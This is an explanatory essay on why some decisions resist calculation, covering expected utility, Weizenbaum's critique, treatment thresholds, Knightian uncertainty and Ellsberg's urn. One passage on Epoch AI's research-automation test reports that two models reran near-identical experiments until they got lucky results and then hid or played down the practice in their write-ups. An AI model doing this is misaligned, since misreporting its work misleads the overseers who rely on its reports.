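# Decisions that cannot be settled by calculation: risk-bearing, accountability and human judgement in AI-assisted choice

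## What a calculation needs before it can settle a decision

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of the options are uncertain. The usual method is to assign numbers to how good and how likely each possible result is, combine them, and choose the option with the highest total. Computers do much of this work. AI systems in business already execute financial transactions and help personnel departments assess job applicants, according to an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review. Some decisions remain open even when all the facts are known and the calculations are finished. They depend on how much risk someone will accept, on values that have no common scale, or on who must answer for the result. Theorists disagree about how common such decisions are, and some think a complete enough calculation would settle them all.

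A calculation settles a decision when the facts, the agreed aims and an agreed rule together determine which option to take, regardless of who does the calculation. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She could end up dry but encumbered, dry and free, or wet. To calculate what to do, she needs a probability of rain, which is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number that expresses how much she values it. (Theorists differ over whether the probability reports her own confidence, the confidence her evidence warrants, or an objective chance.) She also needs a rule for ranking the options using these numbers, and she must be entitled to apply it. That entitlement can be assumed when the walk is her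 own, but not when a guide packs for a school party.

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a 0.6 chance of rain, the example works out like this:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
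| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it has a certain value of 5. She should therefore take it, and anyone who starts from the same inputs will reach the same answer.

The inputs have to be quite precise, however. Suppose the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. The walker still likes being dry and free best and being wet least, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The advice reverses because the spacing between the utilities has changed. Carrying the umbrella used to sit halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so it was worth doing at any chance of rain above one half. Now it sits a third of the way up, so the chance of rain has to exceed two thirds. The unit and the zero point make no difference, so doubling every utility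 and adding seven would not change the advice.

Money is a poor substitute for these numbers. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not. The ticket pays either man 10,000 ducats on average, but 9,000 ducats matters far more to the pauper.

### Hard sums and missing inputs

A calculation may fail to give an answer simply because it would take too long. The rules and aim of checkers are undisputed, but A. L. Samuel, who wrote an early program that learned the game, estimated that a complete search would involve some 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move. At three choices per billionth of a second, that would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) describes how the program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting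 positions with a formula. It adjusted the formula's weights over many games and in time beat a champion player. Faster hardware and better search methods help with any problem of this sort.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, based a theory of organisations on the idea that neither people nor organisations can gather and process all the information a perfectly rational choice would require, as *Making Choices Rational* (Meyer and Werner, 2024) explains. In his account, they settle for an option that is good enough, and he hoped that computers would help them do better. A few problems are beyond any computer, however fast. For example, no program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop running. Moor observes that this limit seems to apply to people as well, so it is no reason to give the question to a person.

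More computing power cannot supply an input that a calculation lacks. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority. People had to set the figure of 20 per cent and choose seniority over performance or family need, and the printout is no evidence for either choice.

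When a calculation cannot settle a decision, the problem usually lies in one of four inputs. Probabilities may be missing because nobody has a record of similar cases to estimate them from. Risk attitude, meaning how much expected gain a person would give up to avoid or obtain a spread of outcomes, varies between sensible people, and risk-weighted theories represent it separately in the decision rule. A common scale of values may not exist for, say, a career in music and a career in medicine, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. People who accept the same numbers can still dispute who has the authority to decide, and with it who must account for the result.

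The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, lists imprecise probabilities, risk aversion, goods without a common measure, and infinite values, which break the arithmetic, among the major challenges to expected utility. Authority is not on the list, since the expected utility formula has no term for who may use it. Moor separates the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. For example, many people may be able to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time holds the office.

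### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known early case that some decisions do not belong to computers in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation, and it disturbed him that psychiatrists took it seriously. The Social Science Research Council's short summary, which has the same title as the book, describes its central contrast as one between deciding, a computational activity that people can program, and choosing, which is the product of judgement and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion. Weizenbaum thought "judgment" was the wrong word for a computer's conclusion, which would be "nothing more than a determined calculation" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

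The vocabulary never became standard. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) uses the terms the other way round. It says that software agents choose from menus of alternatives but do not decide, because a decision taker needs a role that gives the decision weight for others. The disagreement is mostly about words, since on both accounts selecting an option by a procedure is the part that a machine can do.

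Weizenbaum allowed that machines might reach correct decisions in courts and in psychiatry, but he objected to the grounds on which they would reach them. The limits of computers, he wrote, are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts" (quoted in Capurro, 2022, *Joseph Weizenbaum*). *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a sympathetic review, takes his aim to be a limit on quantification rather than on machine intelligence. His objection was also political. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, and *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces part of his thinking to Hannah Arendt's complaint that the makers of policy "did not judge; they calculated".

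Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A doctor from elsewhere may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone born in it, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at decisions about infections. Weizenbaum also left it unclear whether the unacceptable "bases" were the machine's internal workings or the reasons it could offer, and Moor found no proof that people must always reject either. Angus worried instead that the book attacks calculation at length without saying what judgement is. The article in the MIT Sloan Management Review lists imagination, reflection, valuation and empathy among the capacities that judgement draws on. This partly fills the gap, but a list of capacities gives no way of telling a good judgement from a bad one.

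Weizenbaum argued, in part, that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. A capable enough machine would remove that premise. His point about oughts holds up better, because somebody has to say what a calculation is for. Moor accepted that much, and would let computers make a very wide range of decisions but never decide what people's basic goals and values should be.

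### The case for calculating all the way

The opposite hope is much older. The seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted a formal language so exact that people in dispute could write down their claims and find the mistake by working through them. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, his motto was *Calculemus*, "let us calculate". He also used a softer way of reasoning, his "art of controversies", which *A two-pronged dialectic* examines. By the early 1950s, according to a project page of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the hope of reducing decision-making and even reason to algorithmic rules had spread through psychology, economics and political theory.

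Expected utility theorists have the most careful version of the idea, and it rests on a theorem. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who ranks lotteries, and they set four conditions on the ranking:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
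- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes their order.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. Leonard Savage later gave conditions that yield the person's probabilities as well.

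To find the utility a walker assigns to carrying an umbrella, we can offer her an imaginary lottery that leaves her dry and unencumbered with some probability and wet otherwise. We raise the probability until she finds the lottery exactly as good as carrying the umbrella. If that happens at one half, carrying the umbrella has a utility halfway between those of the other two outcomes. On this view, we can often supply an input that seems to be missing by asking her another question. Her answers, and so the utilities, will reflect her caution and how she trades comfort against convenience.

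Disagreement between people is harder to remove. Two walkers with different utilities can both calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions. They also cannot just average their utilities, because utilities derived from different people's preferences have no shared unit. A theorist can avoid this problem by making the inputs objective. John Broome takes utility to measure how good an outcome is, regardless of what any particular person wants, and probability can likewise represent the degree of belief that the evidence supports. If there is one correct set of numbers, any remaining disagreement means that someone has made a mistake.

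That condition is demanding, and the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem turns preferences that are already complete into numbers, so it cannot help a person who has not yet formed a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility suggests there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, and someone torn between those lives will be just as torn when the choice is posed as a lottery. As the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry puts it, the theory sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Defenders can answer that reason requires complete preferences, so the torn person ought to make up their mind. That may be so, but the person would then settle the matter by making up their mind, and the calculation would only record the result.

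### From advice to full delegation

People can give a computer a larger or smaller part in a decision. In decision support, the system supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, is an example. A physician answered questions about laboratory results, the site of the infection and the patient's allergies. The program then recommended a drug and could explain how it had reached its conclusion. Moor reports that experts in an early evaluation found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

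With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it, as when a program writes a prescription and a doctor has to sign it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a pump adjusts a dose and a nurse monitors the display. Under full delegation, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

These arrangements differ in how late a person can add something the designers left out. A physician who consults a program can still take into account that this patient would rather risk a longer illness than take a drug that may damage her hearing. The nurse can do so only by noticing in time. Under full delegation, the patient's attitude to risk has to be in the system before it starts, or the system will use whatever trade-off its designers built in.

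More human control is not always better. Moor rejects the maxim that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He imagines a case in which computers drive the cars, deaths and injuries fall sharply, and the accident rate soars whenever passengers take over. That would give us a strong moral argument for locking passengers out of the controls. The argument works because everyone in the story already agrees on the aim and can tell from the accident record that computers drive better.

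## Judgements that can be checked and judgements that can only be weighed

Accident records can show whether one driver, human or machine, is safer than another, but not how much journey time a city should give up to prevent one road death a year. People can argue about the second question well or badly, and may come to agree, even though they can't look up the answer.

A verifiable judgement is one that a proof, a test or a later event can show to be right or wrong. A weighable judgement is one that people can support with better or worse reasons, although no test can show it to be correct. There are four cases to tell apart:

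- Checked by proof: a mathematician claims that a number is prime, or a programmer claims that a piece of code sorts every possible list correctly.
- Checked by a later event: a doctor predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within a month.
- Checkable in principle only: an engineer claims that a bridge would survive an earthquake that may never come, or a demographer forecasts the world's population in 2300.
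- Not checkable at all: a judge decides that a theft deserves two years in prison.

The claims about the bridge and the population can be checked in principle, because some observation would settle them. Anyone who must act on them today has to rely on the quality of the reasoning, as with the prison sentence. But more evidence brings the engineer closer to a fact, while a judge who knew everything about the theft and the thief would still have to choose a sentence. Some philosophers believe that one sentence is objectively right. Even if they are correct, the judgement can still only be weighed, because no test would reveal which sentence that is.

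Probabilities can be checked over many cases. If a doctor gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient has it, the doctor was not necessarily wrong. But of 200 patients given that probability, about 30 should have the disease, and if 80 do, the doctor's probabilities are much too low.

### Predictive and evaluative judgements

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, similarly distinguish predictive judgements, which aim at a true value, from evaluative judgements, which depend partly on the values of the person making them. A sales forecast is predictive and a prison sentence is evaluative. They study noise, or unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, and their analysis shows what is lost when there is no true value.

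For predictive judgements, the average squared error is the sum of the square of the bias (how far the judgements are off on average) and the square of the noise (how widely they scatter). Suppose five underwriters estimate a loss at 104, 106, 108, 110 and 112 thousand pounds, and it turns out to be 100 thousand. Their average is 108, so the bias is 8 and its square is 64. The square of the noise is the average squared distance of the estimates from 108, which is 8. The average squared error is therefore 72.

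A prison sentence has no correct value, like the 100 thousand, to compare it with, so nobody can calculate the bias. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes the book's concession that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments" for this reason. The scatter is still measurable, because that requires only several judgements of the same case. UChicago News, in an interview with Sunstein, describes a 1981 study in which some 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three. In one case the average term was 8.5 years and the harshest was life.

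Kahneman told The Conversation that diversity of opinion is often desirable, and that noise is "the variability where you don't want it". Somebody therefore has to decide where variation is unwelcome, and that decision is a value judgement.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, draws a similar line for AI in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He would leave fact-based decisions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, to either people or machines, depending on which are more accurate, and he expects that machines eventually will be. He would leave judgement-based decisions to people because they have no single right answer, as when setting immigration policy or weighing one person's right to play music against another's right to quiet.

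A reader commented below the essay that there probably is an objectively best answer once you decide how to aggregate a society's values. That is a fair statement of the case for calculation, but the answer can depend on which aggregation rule you choose. Suppose six neighbours each want music with a strength of 1 and four each want quiet with a strength of 3. Music wins a vote by six to four, but quiet wins by twelve to six if you add up the strengths. Neither calculation shows which rule is the right one to use.

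A different problem with Schneier's tumour example is that it involves both kinds of judgement, as decisions often do. Whether the tumour is cancerous has a factual answer, but a doctor who has only a probability must also decide how high it has to be before anyone operates.

### Early prostate cancer

A man whose cancer is still confined to the prostate has three main options: surgery to remove the gland, radiation, or regular blood tests with treatment only if something changes. In the ProtecT trial, British researchers randomly assigned 1,643 such men to these options. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported on deaths and the spread of the disease after a median of 15 years. A companion paper by Donovan and colleagues, *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2023), covers the side effects in the last two rows.

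| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Used pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Leaked faeces, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

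Whether surgery saves lives can be checked, but the trial leaves the question partly open. If the three options were equally good, chance alone would produce differences in cancer deaths at least this large about half the time. But with only 45 such deaths, the data are compatible with surgery cutting the death rate by two thirds or raising it by two fifths. Following more patients for longer would narrow that range.

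Out of every 100 men with prostate cancer, surgery rather than monitoring prevented about five cases of spread and left roughly ten more men using pads for leaking urine. These figures don't settle how a man should compare the two harms. On those two counts alone, surgery is worth it only if he thinks spread is more than about twice as bad as leakage. Adding sexual function, hormone treatment and the operation itself would make the comparison more complete, but he would also have to decide how much each one matters.

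The table also omits the burden of living with an untreated cancer. By the end of follow-up, 61 per cent of the men assigned to monitoring had had surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy and colleagues note that many of the early switches came without evidence that the disease had progressed, which they attribute to probable anxiety in patients or their doctors. They conclude that the choice involves weighing benefits against harms, and they do not name a best treatment for everyone.

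### The treatment threshold

The men in ProtecT knew that they had cancer. In many cases a doctor has to decide about treatment before anyone is sure that the patient is ill. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, set out a rule for this situation in 1975. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and C the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which is when

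p > C / (B + C).

If B is 9 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 per cent. If C is 3 instead, the threshold is 3/12, or 25 per cent. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the patient needs to say only how many times worse it would be to miss the disease than to be treated unnecessarily, without measuring either in units of health.

Suppose two patients each have a 15 per cent chance of the disease, and both put B at 9. The treatment can damage hearing, so one of them, a violinist, puts C at 3, while the other puts it at 1. For the violinist, treatment is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 3 = −1.2, so she should refuse it. For the other patient, it is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5, so she should accept. Both choices are right, even though the patients agree on every medical fact and use the same rule.

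Their disagreement is narrower than it may look. How often the drug damages hearing, and by how much, is verifiable. So, to some extent, is how people feel about the loss a few years later, and the violinist could be wrong about how badly she would take it. What remains for her to weigh is how much that loss should count against the danger of an untreated disease. (The rule also assumes that she should maximise expected utility, so a special aversion to risk could move her threshold again.)

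A hospital that uses one threshold for everybody cannot serve both patients. At 10 per cent it treats the violinist against her wishes, and at 25 per cent it leaves the other patient untreated against hers. Diagnostic software that displays "treat" or "do not treat" instead of a probability has the same problem, because its developers have picked one ratio of B to C for every patient, knowingly or not.

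### Rudner and Jeffrey on who sets the threshold

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid picking such ratios. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

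Scientists therefore make value judgements as scientists, not only as citizens. Rudner contrasted the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and probability theorist, rejected the first step in 1956. He argued that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people act on those probabilities according to their own values. Jeffrey added that a scientist could not set a sensible threshold for acceptance anyway, because she does not know how people will use her result. A doctor who treats children and a vet who treats monkeys may both rely on a finding that a vaccine is safe, but they need different levels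 of assurance.

Jeffrey's advice is good for the two patients, because a laboratory that reports "15 per cent" rather than "negative" lets each of them apply her own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15 per cent, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it, and he seems right about that. A better objection is that scientists have to make judgements to obtain the number in the first place. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed experiments that exposed rats to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver in different years disagreed about how many showed cancer. Someone had to classify the borderline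 slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and a policy of calling them cancer leads to different mistakes from a policy of calling them harmless.

People who label scans to train a diagnostic system face the same choice. They can record their doubt about a borderline scan instead of forcing it into a category, as Jeffrey would recommend, but they cannot do so for every small decision about what to measure and which data to discard. Reporting probabilities leaves most, but not all, of the weighing to the person whose values are at stake.

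### Training on answers that software can check

The distinction also helps explain why AI systems have improved faster at some tasks than others. When a program can check an answer, developers can use the check as a training signal. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an equation and two are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training software subtracts this average from each reward, which gives 0.75 for the correct attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. It then adjusts the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely.

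The check takes almost no effort, gives the same result every time and needs no person, so developers can repeat the process over millions of attempts. This method suits code that must pass tests and mathematical proofs written in a language that a computer can verify. A human expert might grade a few dozen research plans in a day, and a second expert might disagree with many of the grades. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts what agents can do on verifiable tasks with their lack of creativity and judgement in open-ended research. It leaves open whether more targeted training could remove that limitation.

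Where no automatic check exists, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Experts write the list, and a person or another model awards the points. For example, one letter explaining a diagnosis to a patient might be complete but hard to follow, while another is clear but omits a rare side effect. A rubric with six points for completeness and four for clarity favours the complete letter by six to four. Swapping the points reverses the result. A rubric helps graders judge consistently by breaking a vague question into smaller ones, but the experts still have to weigh completeness against clarity when they assign the points, and a model trained on the rubric learns that weighting.

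Rubrics are useful for measuring AI systems as well as for training them. The research group Epoch AI drew up tasks from its staff's regular work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In November, Epoch ran a follow-up test of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

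### Whether the line moves

People have often called a skill a matter of judgement when they simply had no test for it. Experienced scientists, for example, are supposed to have research taste, a feel for which experiments are worth running, but they find it hard to explain.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores part of research judgement by its results. It gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the outcomes, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each run had 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. The study compared the models with the best attempt by human experts, using 24 experts in all and at least two for each problem. A model that needed 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 would score 2. Anthropic's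 Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe these problems as "deliberately easy to verify". In four of them, they hid the scoring method from two older models, which had to guess what a good solution would look like. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experiment also does not show how people would have coped, because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, it suggests that part of what looks like good judgement depends on having a clear target.

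*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test, which required more originality. Two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a lucky result, then hid or played down the practice in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still did not fully solve the task.

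Models did well in TasteVal and poorly in Epoch's test, but both tests scored judgements that can be checked. A new training technique either raises performance or does not, and Epoch's researchers could catch the inflated claims because they could check them. The task the models failed in Epoch's test was difficult, but a test could still settle it, and better models may well succeed. TasteVal found no invented component in any of the 540 model submissions it classified, or in the human experts' submissions, so its evidence on originality does not separate people from machines either.

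Neither test covered the choice of which problems are worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste but say they did not measure. Other researchers have tried to measure it, and they have had to choose a stand-in for the right answer. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison is a sound test of whether a model can anticipate researchers, but it cannot show that the researchers picked the right problems.

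Anthropic used expert opinion in its TASTE benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Some judgements that could once only be weighed can now be checked, mainly those that were checkable in principle but had no practical test. Choosing which problem to study is partly a judgement of this kind, since it involves predicting whether a project will work. It also involves value judgements that a longer record of past projects cannot settle, such as whether a cure for a rare disease would be worth more than a small improvement in a common one. Kahneman told The Conversation that people may eventually not be needed for many decisions, once it is possible to structure the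 problems in regular ways and gather enough data about them. That is plausible for diagnosis and insurance. For sentencing, the data would be past sentences, and a system that predicted them perfectly would reproduce whatever was wrong with them.

### Whether "weighable" means arbitrary

Even when no test can show a judgement to be correct, reasons can rule out some answers without narrowing them down to one. The lack of a test therefore does not mean that one answer is as good as another and we might as well toss a coin.

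A judgement that can only be weighed can still rest on a false belief, as when a man chooses prostate surgery because he thinks it is certain to halve his risk of dying of the disease. It can also depend on something irrelevant, as when a judge is harsher on a Monday, or conflict with the person's other commitments. A patient who puts B at 9 and C at 3 and then accepts treatment at a probability of 15 per cent has to revise something, although nobody else can tell her what. Kahneman and colleagues recommend evaluating unverifiable judgements by the process that produced them, and these are all faults in that process.

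Disagreement also shrinks when people compare reasons, which would be surprising if the answers were arbitrary. In TASTE, researchers' first ratings of the proposals predicted other researchers' preferences only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After the raters discussed their scores and all but the confident ones were dropped, the figure rose to 68 per cent. The other researchers had not taken part in those discussions, so the rise does not merely reflect raters persuading one another. However, some of the gain must come from dropping the closest calls, and people with the same training may share blind spots.

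The sceptic is right that consistency is not enough. A court whose judges all gave ten years for stealing bread would have no noise. To criticise its sentences, we would have to argue about what theft deserves, comparing it with other crimes and considering the purposes of punishment and the effect on the thief's family. We could show in this way that ten years is far too long, but we probably couldn't show that six weeks is right and seven is wrong, and the choice between those two may well be arbitrary.

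## When no sound probabilities are available

A doctor can give a patient a 15 per cent chance of having a disease because many earlier patients had similar symptoms. A manufacturer deciding whether to double the size of her factory can estimate her chances of making the extra sales, but she has no record of near-identical factories to check the estimate against. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can give well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. Theorists still dispute whether it is a separate condition or a severe form of ordinary ignorance.

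### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability:

- A priori: a mathematician calculates that a perfect die has a one in six chance of showing a six, and has no need to throw it.
- Statistical: an insurer counts how many buildings of a certain type burned down in past years.
- Estimate: the manufacturer judges how likely her extension is to succeed, with no valid way of grouping it with other cases.

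He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured in either of the first two ways, and kept "uncertainty" for the estimates. A business can treat a risk as a cost. Suppose a champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows that 3 in every 100 do, and each bottle costs £9.70 to fill. The 97 that survive effectively cost £10 each, and the maker sets the price accordingly. Fire insurance turns risk into a regular cost for building owners, who each own too few buildings for their losses to average out.

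Knight did not think the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. No case is absolutely unique, so anyone can group cases together by defining similarity loosely enough. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure against a coronation being postponed, or against the weather in a place that kept no weather records, and Knight observed that when they guessed competently, the premiums on such contracts still covered the losses. He also conceded that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated decision.

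People with an estimate still have to decide how much to trust it. The manufacturer might think that the extension will probably be profitable and also that she is a poor judge of such things. Knight wrote that her action depends as much on her confidence in her opinion as on how favourable that opinion is.

Later readers have disagreed about where he thought the uncertainty came from. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, find three elements in his account: the future is partly undetermined, people know only part of what there is to know, and they act on their own beliefs about it. More information would fill some of the gaps in people's knowledge, but the future would still be partly undetermined.

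### Why uncertainty produces profit

Knight wanted to explain why profit exists. If every firm knew the probabilities, each would count its expected losses as costs, and competition would push prices down until they only just covered costs. Profit therefore depends on something that firms cannot price in advance.

In Knight's account, some people take charge of production and promise everyone else a fixed income. Suppose an owner commits to paying £900,000 in wages, rent and interest before she knows what her goods will sell for. She keeps £100,000 if they sell for £1 million, but has to find £200,000 if they sell for £700,000. Her workers have given up control of the business in return for a guaranteed wage. He thought the guarantee and the control belong together, because few people would guarantee the results of someone else's work without the power to direct it.

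The owner cannot insure against this danger. Knight accepted that one person's good and bad guesses tend to cancel out over many decisions, but this becomes clear only afterwards, and a working life is too short to produce much of a record. An insurer would also struggle to tell an honest mistake from carelessness, because the difference lies mostly in the owner's thinking, which the insurer cannot observe.

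The claim that profit rewards good judgement is only roughly true. Profit is whatever remains after the fixed payments, and it can be negative. Knight admitted that results depend on both the quality of a person's judgement and accident, and that we cannot separate the two, so one very profitable year is weak evidence that the owner judged well.

### Ellsberg's urn

Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation who afterwards became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, found a way to show that the distinction affects how people choose. In the best-known example in Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you may choose between bets on its colour:

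| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each choice seems sensible because the chances of winning the preferred bet are known: 30 in 90 for red, and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

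No single set of probabilities fits both choices, however. Red has a probability of 1/3, so if black has a probability of b, yellow has a probability of 2/3 − b. Anyone who prefers red to black because it is more likely to win must think that b is less than 1/3. The bet on red or yellow wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 − b, which is 1 − b, while the bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3. Preferring black or yellow therefore means that 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, so b must be *more* than 1/3.

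Ordinary caution about risk cannot explain the pattern. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility and likes money will pick the bet with the better chance of winning, however cautious they are.

Ellsberg tried the bets on other economists and decision theorists, gave them time to reconsider, and pointed out that the usual answers violate Leonard Savage's theory. Some changed their answers or had never given the usual ones. Others, including Savage himself, kept the usual ones. This was an informal survey of hypothetical choices, but laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards found the same pattern. A minority of people prefer the unknown odds.

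Knight had made a similar comparison between a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls and another who knows the proportions. He supposed that the first man would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely. Ellsberg remarked that if this were true, Knight's distinction would be of little use for explaining how people behave. Ellsberg's evidence supports the distinction by showing that Knight was wrong about how the first man would bet.

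### A rule without a single probability

Several rules can reproduce the usual choices. The simplest is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. The chooser starts with a set of probabilities she considers possible, rather than a single probability for each outcome. She calculates each option's expected utility under every member of the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

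In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If $100 counts as 1 and nothing as 0, the bet on red is worth 1/3 in every case. The bet on black could be worth as little as 0, so the rule recommends red. The bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as 1/3, while the bet on black or yellow is always worth 2/3, so the rule recommends black or yellow. These are the choices people usually make.

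Comparing options by their lowest expected value across a range of probabilities avoids the need for a single sound probability, but somebody still has to choose the range. Suppose the factory extension would gain £10 million if demand grows and lose £4 million if it does not. With a probability p of growth, its expected value in millions is 10p − 4(1 − p), or 14p − 4. If the manufacturer thinks p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest expected value is a gain of £0.2 million, so under this rule she should build. If she widens the range to between 0.2 and 0.8, the lowest expected value is a loss of £1.2 million, and she should not. The market and the midpoint of 0.5 are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how far wrong she thinks she could be.

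Looking only at the worst case is another choice. Ellsberg proposed a milder rule that takes a weighted average of the bet's worst value and its value under the chooser's best estimate. If her best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common, the bet on black has an estimated value of $33.33 and a worst value of $0 (treating dollars as utility, for simplicity). If she gives her estimate a weight of one quarter, she values the bet at $8.33. She would be following ordinary expected utility theory with a weight of one, and maxmin with a weight of zero.

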